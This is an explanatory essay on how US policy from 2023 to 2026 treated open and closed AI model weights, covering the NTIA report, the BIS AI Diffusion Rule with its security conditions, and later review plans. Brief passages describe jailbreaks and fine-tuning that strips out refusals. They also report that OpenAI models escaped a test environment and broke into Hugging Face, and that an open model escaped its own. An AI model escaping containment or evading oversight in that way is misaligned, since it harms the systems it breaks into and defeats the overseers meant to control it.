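# How the US government has treated open and closed AI model weights: the NTIA report and the AI Diffusion Rule

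## Model weights, export controls and the executive order of October 2023

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. The weights and the model's architecture, which specifies the calculations that use them, are enough to run the model. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on servers it controls and offers access only to the running model.

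Between October 2023 and January 2025, the Biden administration made two linked decisions about model weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, declined to recommend restrictions on open weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required licences for exports of the most advanced closed weights, which companies already guard, and exempted open weights, which anyone can copy. The reasons for this seemingly backwards arrangement lie partly in how weights behave and partly in how export law already treated published material.

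### What weights are, and what releasing them changes

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the rule, describes how developers build a model. They first design the architecture and write it in code. At that stage, the model's outputs are close to nonsense. They then feed it large quantities of data while an optimisation algorithm repeatedly evaluates the outputs and adjusts the weights until the outputs become useful. For the most advanced models, this takes thousands of specialised chips and several months or more. The architecture and supporting code are often public, or a rival can reverse-engineer them, but nobody can reproduce the weights without the chips.

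Model weights cost a great deal to make but almost nothing to copy. Ordinary computers can store, duplicate and send them, and BIS reasoned that after even one diversion, it would be hard to stop them from spreading around the world.

A model's capabilities depend on more than its weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) also cites the architecture, the training procedure and the kinds of data involved. One model can have several sets of weights: those from the first long training run, snapshots from partway through it, and those produced by fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training for a particular purpose. A developer can publish one set and hold back another.

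People use a closed model through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Users receive the model's outputs but not its weights. The developer can therefore log requests, refuse some of them, close an account or withdraw the model.

Once the weights are public, outsiders can change the model in ways its developer never planned. They can fine-tune it on a language underrepresented in the original training data, shrink it to run on cheaper hardware, or merge it with another model. NTIA noted that such changes take far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and expected the gap to widen.

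The same freedom lets people undo the developer's safety work. Developers usually train advanced models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a chemical weapon. Someone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model to remove those refusals and then share the altered version. Closed models are also vulnerable. Users share "jailbreaks", prompts worded to get past the refusals, and some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API. NTIA still judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

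A developer that publishes weights also cannot take them back or see what people do with them. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete the file, but anyone who has already downloaded it can share it another way. NTIA gave the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution. Two years later, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) started from the same loss of control and argued that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

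People can run open weights on their own or rented machines without sending their data to the developer, which may suit a hospital or a bank. This also gives the developer little chance of noticing misuse. Very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where there is an operator to receive a takedown request, but a small model on a laptop is largely out of reach.

Developers have options between full release and full secrecy. They can give weights only to vetted researchers, release a model in stages to find problems before widening access, or attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though NTIA noted that such terms can be hard to enforce. A company can also publish a base model and build a closed product on top of it. The federal decisions nonetheless depended only on whether the public can get the weights.

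### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies a long set of instructions on subjects from visas to the labelling of synthetic images. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) calls the models of greatest concern "dual-use foundation models". "Dual-use" is an export-control term for things with civilian and military uses, and a foundation model is a general model that people can adapt to many tasks.

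To meet the definition, a model must have learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means predicting missing pieces of the data without human labels. It must contain "at least tens of billions of parameters" (for present purposes, weights) and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples:

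- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A model counts even if its developer ships it with safeguards against these uses, and a harmless model counts if an easy modification would make it dangerous. Judging a model by what it could do without its safety training seems right when strangers will be able to retrain it. Other parts of the definition are vague. "Tens of billions" sets no exact minimum, though NTIA gave models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as an example of what the definition excludes, and the order included no test for when a risk is serious.

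Section 4.2 based its reporting duty on the number of calculations in a training run, which was easier to measure. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or showed an intent to do so. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to report their training runs, who owned and held the resulting weights, and the physical and digital security around both. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

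Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained using "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Anyone with a computing cluster also had to report it if it was housed in a single data centre, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at exactly that speed, a cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs fall short of the theoretical maximum, so a few weeks is more realistic.

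Section 4.2 required a company to describe how it protected its weights, but it set no minimum standard of protection, forbade no model and left the company free to publish the weights afterwards. The duty applied equally to open and closed developers. A neighbouring provision required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, again with 10²⁶ operations as part of the interim test. BIS later used the same number as the threshold for its licence requirement.

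Section 4.6 of the order was devoted to open weights. In it, Biden cited "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", including the removal of safeguards. He did not say whether the benefits outweighed the risks, and gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report back. The department was to act through the head of NTIA and consult the Secretary of State. The public consultation was to cover the dangers of fine-tuning and of removing safeguards, the value of open weights to research (including research on AI safety), and voluntary, regulatory or international mechanisms for managing the risks.

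NTIA requested comment in February 2024 and received 332 responses, according to its project web page, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). It also held two public events. In July, it concluded that the evidence did not settle whether restrictions were warranted then or would be later.

### How export controls work

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers, exporters need a licence to send certain goods, software and technology to certain places or people. Officials reviewing an application consider who the recipient is and how likely the item is to end up with someone else. For many items, the regulations set a starting point for that review, a presumption of either approval or denial. Licence exceptions let exporters who meet stated conditions skip the application.

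The items that need this scrutiny appear on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). According to BIS's *Classify your item*, the number has five characters: a digit for the broad category, a letter for the product group and three digits for the specific entry. The entry BIS created for advanced closed weights, 4E091, is therefore in category 4 (computers) and group E (technology). An item that is subject to the regulations but fits no entry is labelled EAR99 and usually needs no licence.

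BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers sending an item out of the United States "in any manner", so copying a file of controlled weights to a server in Frankfurt is an export. Answering a question from a user in Frankfurt does not export the weights, since they do not move, and BIS placed no new restrictions on access through APIs.

Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export. The law treats it as a "deemed export" to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian engineer on a temporary visa gains access to controlled technology in California, for example, that is an export to India. Releases to US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status do not count, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a control on weights could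 have required licences for ordinary staff access. BIS avoided most of that problem in the 2025 rule by exempting people who work for firms with headquarters in the United States or in a list of partner countries.

Publication is the most important concept for open weights. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as the regulation stood in August 2026, unclassified technology or software is outside the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website, putting it in an open library or distributing it freely at a conference open to the interested public is enough. This goes further than a licence exception, which spares the exporter an application but leaves the item under BIS's authority. Published material is generally not subject to the regulations at all, so BIS has no licence to which it could attach conditions.

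The exclusion does not cover some published encryption software, or files that a machine tool can use directly to make the frame or receiver of a firearm, even after someone has posted them online. BIS can therefore control particular kinds of published material, and anyone who wants it to control published weights could cite these two cases as loose precedents.

Some developers post weights under licences that limit redistribution, and the text also does not make clear whether such a posting is "without restrictions". BIS did not discuss this at length in the 2025 rule, which defined a closed-weight model as one whose weights are not published.

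This default explains much of the difference in treatment. When BIS left open weights out of the rule, it described the choice as consistent with its general practice and cited the NTIA report. Controlling open weights would have meant breaking with a long-standing exclusion, whereas BIS could control closed weights just by adding an entry to the list. Licensing is also hard to apply to open weights, because officials who review an application are judging a particular recipient, and a public download doesn't have one.

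### From the order to the repeal of the rule

Biden's order was a presidential directive that a successor could revoke with a signature. BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), so revoking the order did not by itself end the rule.

- 30 October 2023: Biden signed Executive Order 14110.
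- 26 February 2024: NTIA published its request for comment on widely available weights.
- 30 July 2024: NTIA published its report.
- 13 January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, with most compliance due from 15 May.
- 20 January 2025: President Donald Trump revoked the order, a date confirmed in NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the federal standards institute.
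- 13 May 2025: the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).
- 19 November 2026: BIS formally repealed the rule as part of a new regulation on chips, as Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) and Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, reported.

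## The case for leaving open weights unrestricted: the NTIA report of July 2024

NTIA based its case on marginal risk, the added danger of publishing weights compared with the tools people already have. If a criminal can get the same help from a closed model or a search engine, keeping the weights private achieves little. The agency did not want restrictions on open models to be stricter than those on other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks.

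### Three tests for a marginal risk

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- It is greater for models with public weights than for comparable closed models.
- It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for smaller AI models or non-AI technologies such as search engines.
- It comes from weights that developers have yet to publish, over and above those the public already has.

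The agency judged benefits the same way. The condition about existing weights matters mainly when a government is considering a restriction, because a restriction can do little about files people have already copied.

NTIA accepted that open weights make a model easier to misuse. If a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, someone using a closed version would have to find a jailbreak, and the company might notice and close the account. Someone with the weights could train away the refusals and work in private. But NTIA thought it was unclear how much easier open models would be to misuse, because nobody knew how hard future closed models would be to jailbreak.

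The comparison with other technologies was a stronger argument against restriction. NTIA stated in July 2024 that no current model, open or closed, offered "uplift" (extra help) on such weapons tasks beyond information already on the internet. An attacker also needs materials, laboratory equipment and practical skill, so better instructions may not remove the main obstacle. Even if a new model offered more help than the internet, officials would still have to ask what it added to the open models already released.

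The no-uplift statement applies only to the models of mid-2024. NTIA warned that models trained on confidential or carefully selected data, or much better at multi-step reasoning, might pose new risks. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, less than two months after the report.

Some of the most worrying systems also fit the tests badly. Biological design tools, which help scientists design proteins or DNA, can create new information, while chatbots mostly repeat what is known. Some of these tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters, far below the executive order's "tens of billions". NTIA said officials should consider sufficiently capable tools of any size alongside the larger models. People were also already using open models to make sexual abuse imagery, one of the clearest harms in the report, but those models were generally too small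 to meet the order's definition.

Comparing each release with the previous ones could also miss a large risk that builds up over a series of models, each slightly more dangerous than the last. NTIA partly anticipated this, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. It also recommended setting risk thresholds in advance, which would help because they would not move whenever somebody published a slightly more dangerous model.

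### What NTIA found

NTIA based its findings largely on the 332 public comments and its meetings with outside experts. Most of the available research covered already released models, so NTIA had much less to say about the next generation of models.

On cyberattacks, the agency considered phishing emails, cloned voices, malware, the automated discovery of software flaws, and attacks on other AI models. It expected the largest near-term effect to be on phishing and other ways of tricking people. Beyond that, it found the marginal risk unclear. Attackers could already download free tools such as Metasploit, a program for testing and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and might not bother to rebuild their methods around a language model. Defenders could also use open models to search for flaws, imitate an attacker's methods, or analyse sensitive data without sending it to another company.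 NTIA noted, however, that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally.

The geopolitical risk looked more concrete. NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries. Rival governments could adapt them for target recognition, drone swarms or intelligence work without paying to train their own, which would undercut American controls on chip exports. But OpenAI had told NTIA that it had disrupted state-affiliated hackers who were using ChatGPT, a closed product. NTIA took this as a sign that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. It also saw a diplomatic benefit in open weights, because developing countries that could build on American models might rely less on models from America's rivals.

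That part of the analysis soon became outdated. Two years later, Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, described China as dominating open weights. A rival with strong open models gains less from American ones, so the military argument for restricting American weights is now weaker. The argument about winning foreign users has become stronger since 2024.

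On competition, NTIA began with the tendency of a few large companies to control products that are expensive to create and cheap to copy. It compared the $2.6 billion requested over six years for a national AI research resource with the more than $7 billion that Meta expected to spend on AI chips in 2024 alone. Open weights would not close that gap, and the agency doubted that they would change much among the companies training the most advanced models. It expected the benefits to go to companies that build on existing models, such as a start-up that can make a product without training its own model or depending on a supplier that might cut it off. It also warned that many open models could make the market look more competitive than it is, while a few firms still control most of the computing power and talent.

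Outside scrutiny was the benefit most relevant to safety. NTIA considered access to weights necessary for most useful testing of a model, though not enough for exhaustive testing. Academics and non-profits can use open models to study how models work internally, look for bias, or test new safeguards. For example, Meta's open model Llama 2 had supported research on training models with human feedback, a technique OpenAI had introduced.

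NTIA concluded that models were changing too fast for anyone to say whether the marginal risks of open weights outweighed their benefits, either overall or in any one area.

### Why NTIA chose monitoring

NTIA considered three policies. The first was to restrict open weights through a ban on publication, export controls, licences for firms that receive weights, or a compulsory staged release. This might keep dangerous models away from terrorists and rival states. NTIA objected that it would also slow safety research and push investment abroad, and that it would achieve little if other countries kept publishing similar models. Some commenters thought the First Amendment would protect publication.

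At the other extreme, the government could leave the matter to the market or promote open models through subsidies and purchasing rules. That would burden developers least, but NTIA thought it would limit the government's ability to understand and prepare for emerging risks, and that promotion might make some of those risks worse.

NTIA chose a policy in between, leaving open weights unrestricted for the time being while building the capacity to restrict them. This policy also has drawbacks, since monitoring needs staff and money, and companies would have to hand over information they would rather keep secret. NTIA also drew on the promotional option by recommending research funding and other support for openness while the monitoring went on.

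NTIA proposed that the monitoring run as a cycle of collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting on it. To collect evidence, the government would support research and encourage audits of leading models, or require audits where it had the authority. NTIA wanted this to include closed models, and it wanted officials to decide which open models should be tested before release. Officials would also keep a list of specific risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk, they would record at least one indicator, a threshold for it, and possible responses to crossing that threshold. An indicator could be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings, or non-technical, such as the availability of a physical material needed to make a weapon.

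Evaluation meant comparing the indicators with the thresholds and measuring how long open models took to match leading closed ones. NTIA called this lag the "policymaking runway" because it is the time the government has to respond before a dangerous ability becomes permanently available to the public. NTIA also wanted better ways of deciding which models deserved attention. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, was too small to meet the executive order's definition, yet it outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests. Any fixed threshold for parameters or training operations would become outdated in the same way.

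The NTIA report said that if marginal risks substantially outweighed marginal benefits, the government could stop a developer from offering a model to the public in any form, or allow hosted access but not publication of the weights. It could also require sites that host models to remove restricted weights. NTIA named export control law as one possible source of authority but did not examine whether it would work. It thought such steps "should require significant evidence of risk", and it often preferred other interventions, such as controlling dangerous materials or improving email filters.

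The NTIA report put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions and recommended that the government start gathering the evidence needed to justify them. It therefore does not support a permanent right to publish weights.

### The danger of learning too late

NTIA conceded the main objection to this approach. Researchers mostly study models that are already released, so evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after the dangerous model is out.

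Waiting to restrict open weights is risky because nobody can recall them once they are published, whereas a government can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary. NTIA answered that a ban would cut off the research needed to understand the risks. This argument is not decisive, because developers can give vetted researchers access to a model without publishing its weights. That would allow some of the research to continue, though far fewer people could take part.

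NTIA's better reply was that closed models can serve as an early warning. It expected abilities found in the leading closed models to appear in open ones "within months or years". If testers find that a new closed model gives real help with a weapon, officials know roughly what to expect from open models and can act before one catches up.

Closed models can give early warning of what open models will be able to do only if they are ahead in the relevant ability. That is plausible for general chatbots, but less so for a specialised biology model that an academic group trains and publishes itself. Testers also have to examine the closed model without its safeguards, since its refusals would hide what an open equivalent could do after a little fine-tuning. And the government has to act before open developers catch up. NTIA took nine months just to get from the executive order to a report. If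 open models trail closed ones by less than that, officials would need their thresholds and legal powers ready before the warning came.

In 2024, NTIA said that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. Some of that capacity came later. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the federal standards institute NIST, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and that September the centre published a comparison between models from DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer, and leading American models. This covers some of the auditing and comparison that NTIA wanted, although a single comparison does not track the lag between open and closed models continuously. Trump revoked the 2023 order, and with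 it the instruction to collect compulsory reports on large training runs.

The closest match to NTIA's proposed thresholds came in 2026 and covered only cyberattacks. In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The government has published no obvious equivalent of NTIA's broader list of risks, with responses to open models planned in advance. It therefore followed the advice to leave open weights unrestricted much more fully than the advice to prepare for restricting them.

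### From monitoring to promotion

The Trump administration moved closer to the option of promoting open weights in July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan left the choice between open and closed release to developers, but called on the government to create a supportive environment for open models. Like the NTIA report, it argued that start-ups could build on open models, that organisations could use them while keeping sensitive data in-house, and that American models might become global standards. It also kept a form of monitoring by giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

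A year later, the industry worried that this support might not last. Chow reported growing speculation that the administration would restrict open models, partly because Chinese ones were popular. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, signed an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) does not include Anthropic, but it does include OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which all sell access to closed models.

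The signatories admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many signatories also stand to profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers. This financial interest does not make their arguments wrong, and most of the arguments also appear in the NTIA report.

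Nvidia and the other signatories of the letter favoured protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas NTIA wanted indicators that would reveal a danger before an open model posed it. The difference is important because waiting for a demonstrated harm gives up the early warning, which was the report's best answer to the problem that a release cannot be reversed.

### The 2026 review and its exemption for open weights

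On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the order behind the cyber benchmark. It set up a voluntary review that could give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Critics doubted that companies could refuse, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called the arrangement voluntary in name only.

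On 4 August, officials previewed the details to AI companies at the White House. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that open models would be exempt. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cited people familiar with the plan as saying that the review would apply only to closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) added that the text ruled out reading it as a restriction on open models after their release.

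There was some reason to start with closed models. The week before the meeting, OpenAI had announced that two of its most advanced models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. But Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* noted that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

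The exemption is harder to justify for testing before release than for export control, where a public download leaves officials with no recipient to assess. Before release, the developer of an open model still holds the weights privately, so the government could test it in the same way as a closed model. The open model arguably needs the test more, since its developer cannot withdraw it if a problem emerges later. NTIA had recommended testing some open models before release largely for this reason. Because open models trail closed ones, tests of closed models might reveal most dangers first, but this supports the exemption only while the lag lasts and only if officials act on the warnings.

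Officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the review to open models, which were then exempt, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). Xinhua also reported that open models might face review if their abilities increased sharply.

As of early December 2026, the exemption appears to stand, as no change has been reported since August. Outsiders cannot confirm this because the White House has kept the text secret. In September, Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the text published, and that open-source developers had largely not received the preview. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, still listed which models the framework covers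 as an open question. The software industry has kept lobbying. On 2 December, Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported that the Business Software Alliance had appealed to Congress.

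## The case for licensing only closed weights: the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

Six months after NTIA advised against restricting open weights, BIS followed that advice in export law. Most of the AI Diffusion Rule set licence requirements and country quotas for chips. It also added an entry to the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of advanced closed models. BIS designed the entry to loosen as open models improved.

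### What ECCN 4E091 covered

BIS applied the entry to the parameters of any model that took 10²⁶ or more operations to train. It judged that licensing models below this threshold would achieve little, because companies already stored them around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. It expected the next generation of models, which would exceed the threshold, to make it significantly easier to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks.

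BIS showed how to count the training operations for a simple network with N parameters. Each piece of data (a word or fragment of a word, for a language model) takes about 2N operations to pass forward through the network and 4N to work back through it and adjust the weights. Training on D pieces therefore takes about 6ND operations, so a model with one trillion parameters reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion pieces.

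The count of training operations included fine-tuning but not collecting and cleaning the data. BIS also tried to close a loophole in which a developer might train a huge private model and then use its outputs to train a smaller one that stayed under the threshold, a technique called distillation. If more than a tenth of the smaller model's training used unpublished data from a single private model, the developer also had to count the operations that produced the data and those that trained the private model.

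Published weights fell outside the entry, as they fall outside the regulations generally. So did a private model built on an open one, as long as the company added little training of its own. The limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the main threshold, and it could rise as open models improved. (BIS wrote 2 × 10²⁵ in the preamble, probably by mistake.)

The rule also excluded closed models that were no better than the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model when a better one was free to download. In the preamble, BIS called these models "less powerful" than the most powerful open-weight model, but the entry itself compares training operations. Officials would estimate how many operations it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. Any closed model trained with fewer operations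 was exempt. The estimate could rise as open models improved, but better algorithms could not lower it.

The two versions can lead to different results. A closed developer with secret, more efficient methods could stay under the estimate and still have a better model than any open one. If an open developer published a way to build an excellent model with little compute, the estimate might stay below 10²⁶ and free no closed developer from the licensing requirement, even if many larger closed models were worse than the open one.

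The invented models below assume that matching the best open model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Model | Training operations | Weights | Did 4E091 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 6 × 10²⁵ | Private | No, because it is below 10²⁶ |
| Birch | 2 × 10²⁶ | Private | No, because it is below the 3 × 10²⁶ needed to match the best open model |
| Cedar | 5 × 10²⁶ | Private | Yes |
| Cedar, after its developer posts the weights online | 5 × 10²⁶ | Public | No, because the weights are published |

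If Cedar became the best open model, its release could also raise the estimate towards 5 × 10²⁶. Other companies could then export closed models below the new estimate without a licence.

If BIS had issued guidance, or the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy had issued technical opinions, a company could use them to classify its own model. Otherwise it could ask BIS to classify the model.

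### Why BIS exempted open weights

The exemption had no practical effect at first, because BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for requiring a license. BIS also assessed that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, because they were trained with less computing power and closed developers kept some of their algorithmic advances secret.

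BIS said that anyone can use open weights, including small groups that study model safety or defences against cyberattacks. Closed weights are available only to the developer, firms that negotiate with it, and anyone who steals them. It added that small companies had used open weights to build many of the leading translation applications, which need expertise that the big AI developers lack.

This comparison is the best argument for the rule. Licensing closed weights inconveniences few legitimate users and protects what the developer already wants to keep secret. BIS also expected the delay itself to be useful, because officials and companies could study each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread around the world.

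BIS presented the exemption as a judgement "for now" and promised to keep monitoring open models, as NTIA had recommended. But the exemption had no upper limit on training compute. Even a model trained with 10²⁸ operations would have been exempt once its weights were published, whatever testers had found in it. BIS could have amended the rule afterwards, but people would already have had the weights.

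### Who could hold controlled weights

A company needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country or to transfer them within a foreign country. The main relief was a licence exception for companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 partners. Twelve of the partners were European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.

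The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, allowed companies from these places to keep weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, if the facility met BIS's security conditions. Microsoft could therefore store a controlled model in Brazil, but a Brazilian company could not use the exception even for a data centre in London.

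Companies based elsewhere had to apply for a licence and faced a presumption of denial. This included companies from some close allies, such as NATO members Poland and Portugal. They could still use American models through an API. BIS justified the strictness by arguing that a single mistake could let a terrorist group obtain a model's weights, giving it permanent access to the model's full abilities.

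The rule also covered weights that foreign companies trained abroad. Export law lets the United States claim authority over some foreign-made products that depend on American technology, and BIS extended this to controlled weights from data centres that used US-controlled chips. BIS believed that nobody could train a model of this size without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with American technology.

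Even where the US had authority, a company did not always need a licence. A French developer, for example, could usually rely on the exception. A Chinese developer could not, but BIS would have struggled to detect it copying its own weights between servers.

The rule was easier to enforce against cloud companies. BIS warned them about customers that rented chips to train a controlled model and whose parent company was outside the United States and the 18 partners. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether such a customer intended to export the weights. If the customer then exported them without a licence, the cloud company might be liable for helping.

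### The conditions against theft

Companies using the exception had until 15 January 2026 to meet the security conditions. The data centre had to follow the federal government's high-security standard for cloud services and pass an outside assessment every year. The server area could have no windows, and the data centre needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

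Staff with unescorted access had to be vetted. People who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country were ineligible. Those who had worked for companies from such countries needed extra checks for continuing ties.

The weights had to be on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. BIS also required the company to limit the output rate of every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, based on how much output the interface needed for legitimate use. If someone could still extract the weights within six months at that rate, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API, such as one for answering prompts or running fine-tuning jobs.

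Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and each takes up two bytes. The whole file is then 2 terabytes, or 2 × 10¹² bytes. Six months is about 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds, so the file could leave in that time at:

2 × 10¹² ÷ (1.58 × 10⁷) ≈ 127,000 bytes a second

This is 127 kilobytes (about one megabit) a second, slower than most home internet connections. A one-gigabit office connection could carry the same file in about four and a half hours. A popular chatbot sends more than 127 kilobytes of text a second, but it already works through a narrow interface, so the condition would have mattered most for the internal tools that engineers use.

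A thief could compress the file before sending it. At half a byte per parameter, it would be 500 gigabytes, and sending it at the same speed would take about six and a half weeks. BIS set the limit as a length of time rather than a speed, so a careful company would have had to allow for compression.

BIS ended the data-centre conditions by stating that none of them applied to "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A company therefore had to stop its weights from leaking at 127 kilobytes a second but could post the entire file on a public website. This exemption is consistent with the aim of preventing theft, but it is harder to reconcile with BIS's wish to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists, who can download a published file like anyone else.

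### Objections to the rule

*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, called the rule "largely symbolic" because of its exemptions, including the one for published weights. That overstates the problem for companies that make their money from closed models, because few of them would give their product away to avoid a licence. But the rule did nothing to stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model. BIS justified this by saying that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks of the models available at the time. That argument did not cover much more capable models.

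The number of training operations is also a crude measure of a model's danger. NTIA had pointed out that a small new model could outperform a much larger old one, and BIS itself acknowledged that closed developers' secret methods gave their models more ability for the same computing power. The entry also did not count the operations a model performs after training, although it was already clear from models such as OpenAI's o1 that longer reasoning before answering can improve results.

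BIS replied that performance generally rises with training operations for a given architecture, and it promised to consider better measures as they appeared. Developers also budget operations before they start training, so they could use the threshold to tell in advance whether they were likely to need a licence, which a test of the finished model would not allow. These seem reasonable grounds for using the threshold as a first filter, but it would have needed regular revision.

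The rule also burdened companies that wanted to deploy closed models abroad. BIS accepted that American developers might have to store models overseas to serve foreign customers well. The exception allowed this, but only in facilities that met the security conditions.

It was much harder to give the weights to a customer outside the partner countries. An Indian bank that wanted to run an American closed model on its own computers probably could not have done so, although it could have downloaded a Chinese open model without needing anyone's permission. BIS answered that such customers could use the API. That would satisfy many of them, but not a bank that wanted to keep its data in-house.

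### The rescission

BIS announced the rescission in May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), BIS promised a formal notice in the Federal Register and a replacement rule.

BIS then left the rule in the regulations without enforcing it. According to Gayed and Bureaucracy Times, BIS formally repealed it only with the chip regulation of November 2026. Because the rule had created 4E091, its repeal should have removed that entry too.

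### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

While 4E091 was still in the regulations but unenforced, the Commerce Department used a different method to restrict two closed models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In an is-informed letter, BIS notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Unlike the 2025 rule, such a letter requires no published threshold or public comment period.

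The letter covered Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before exporting or transferring the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. This was stricter than the 2025 rule, which exempted permanent staff of companies from the United States and the partner countries.

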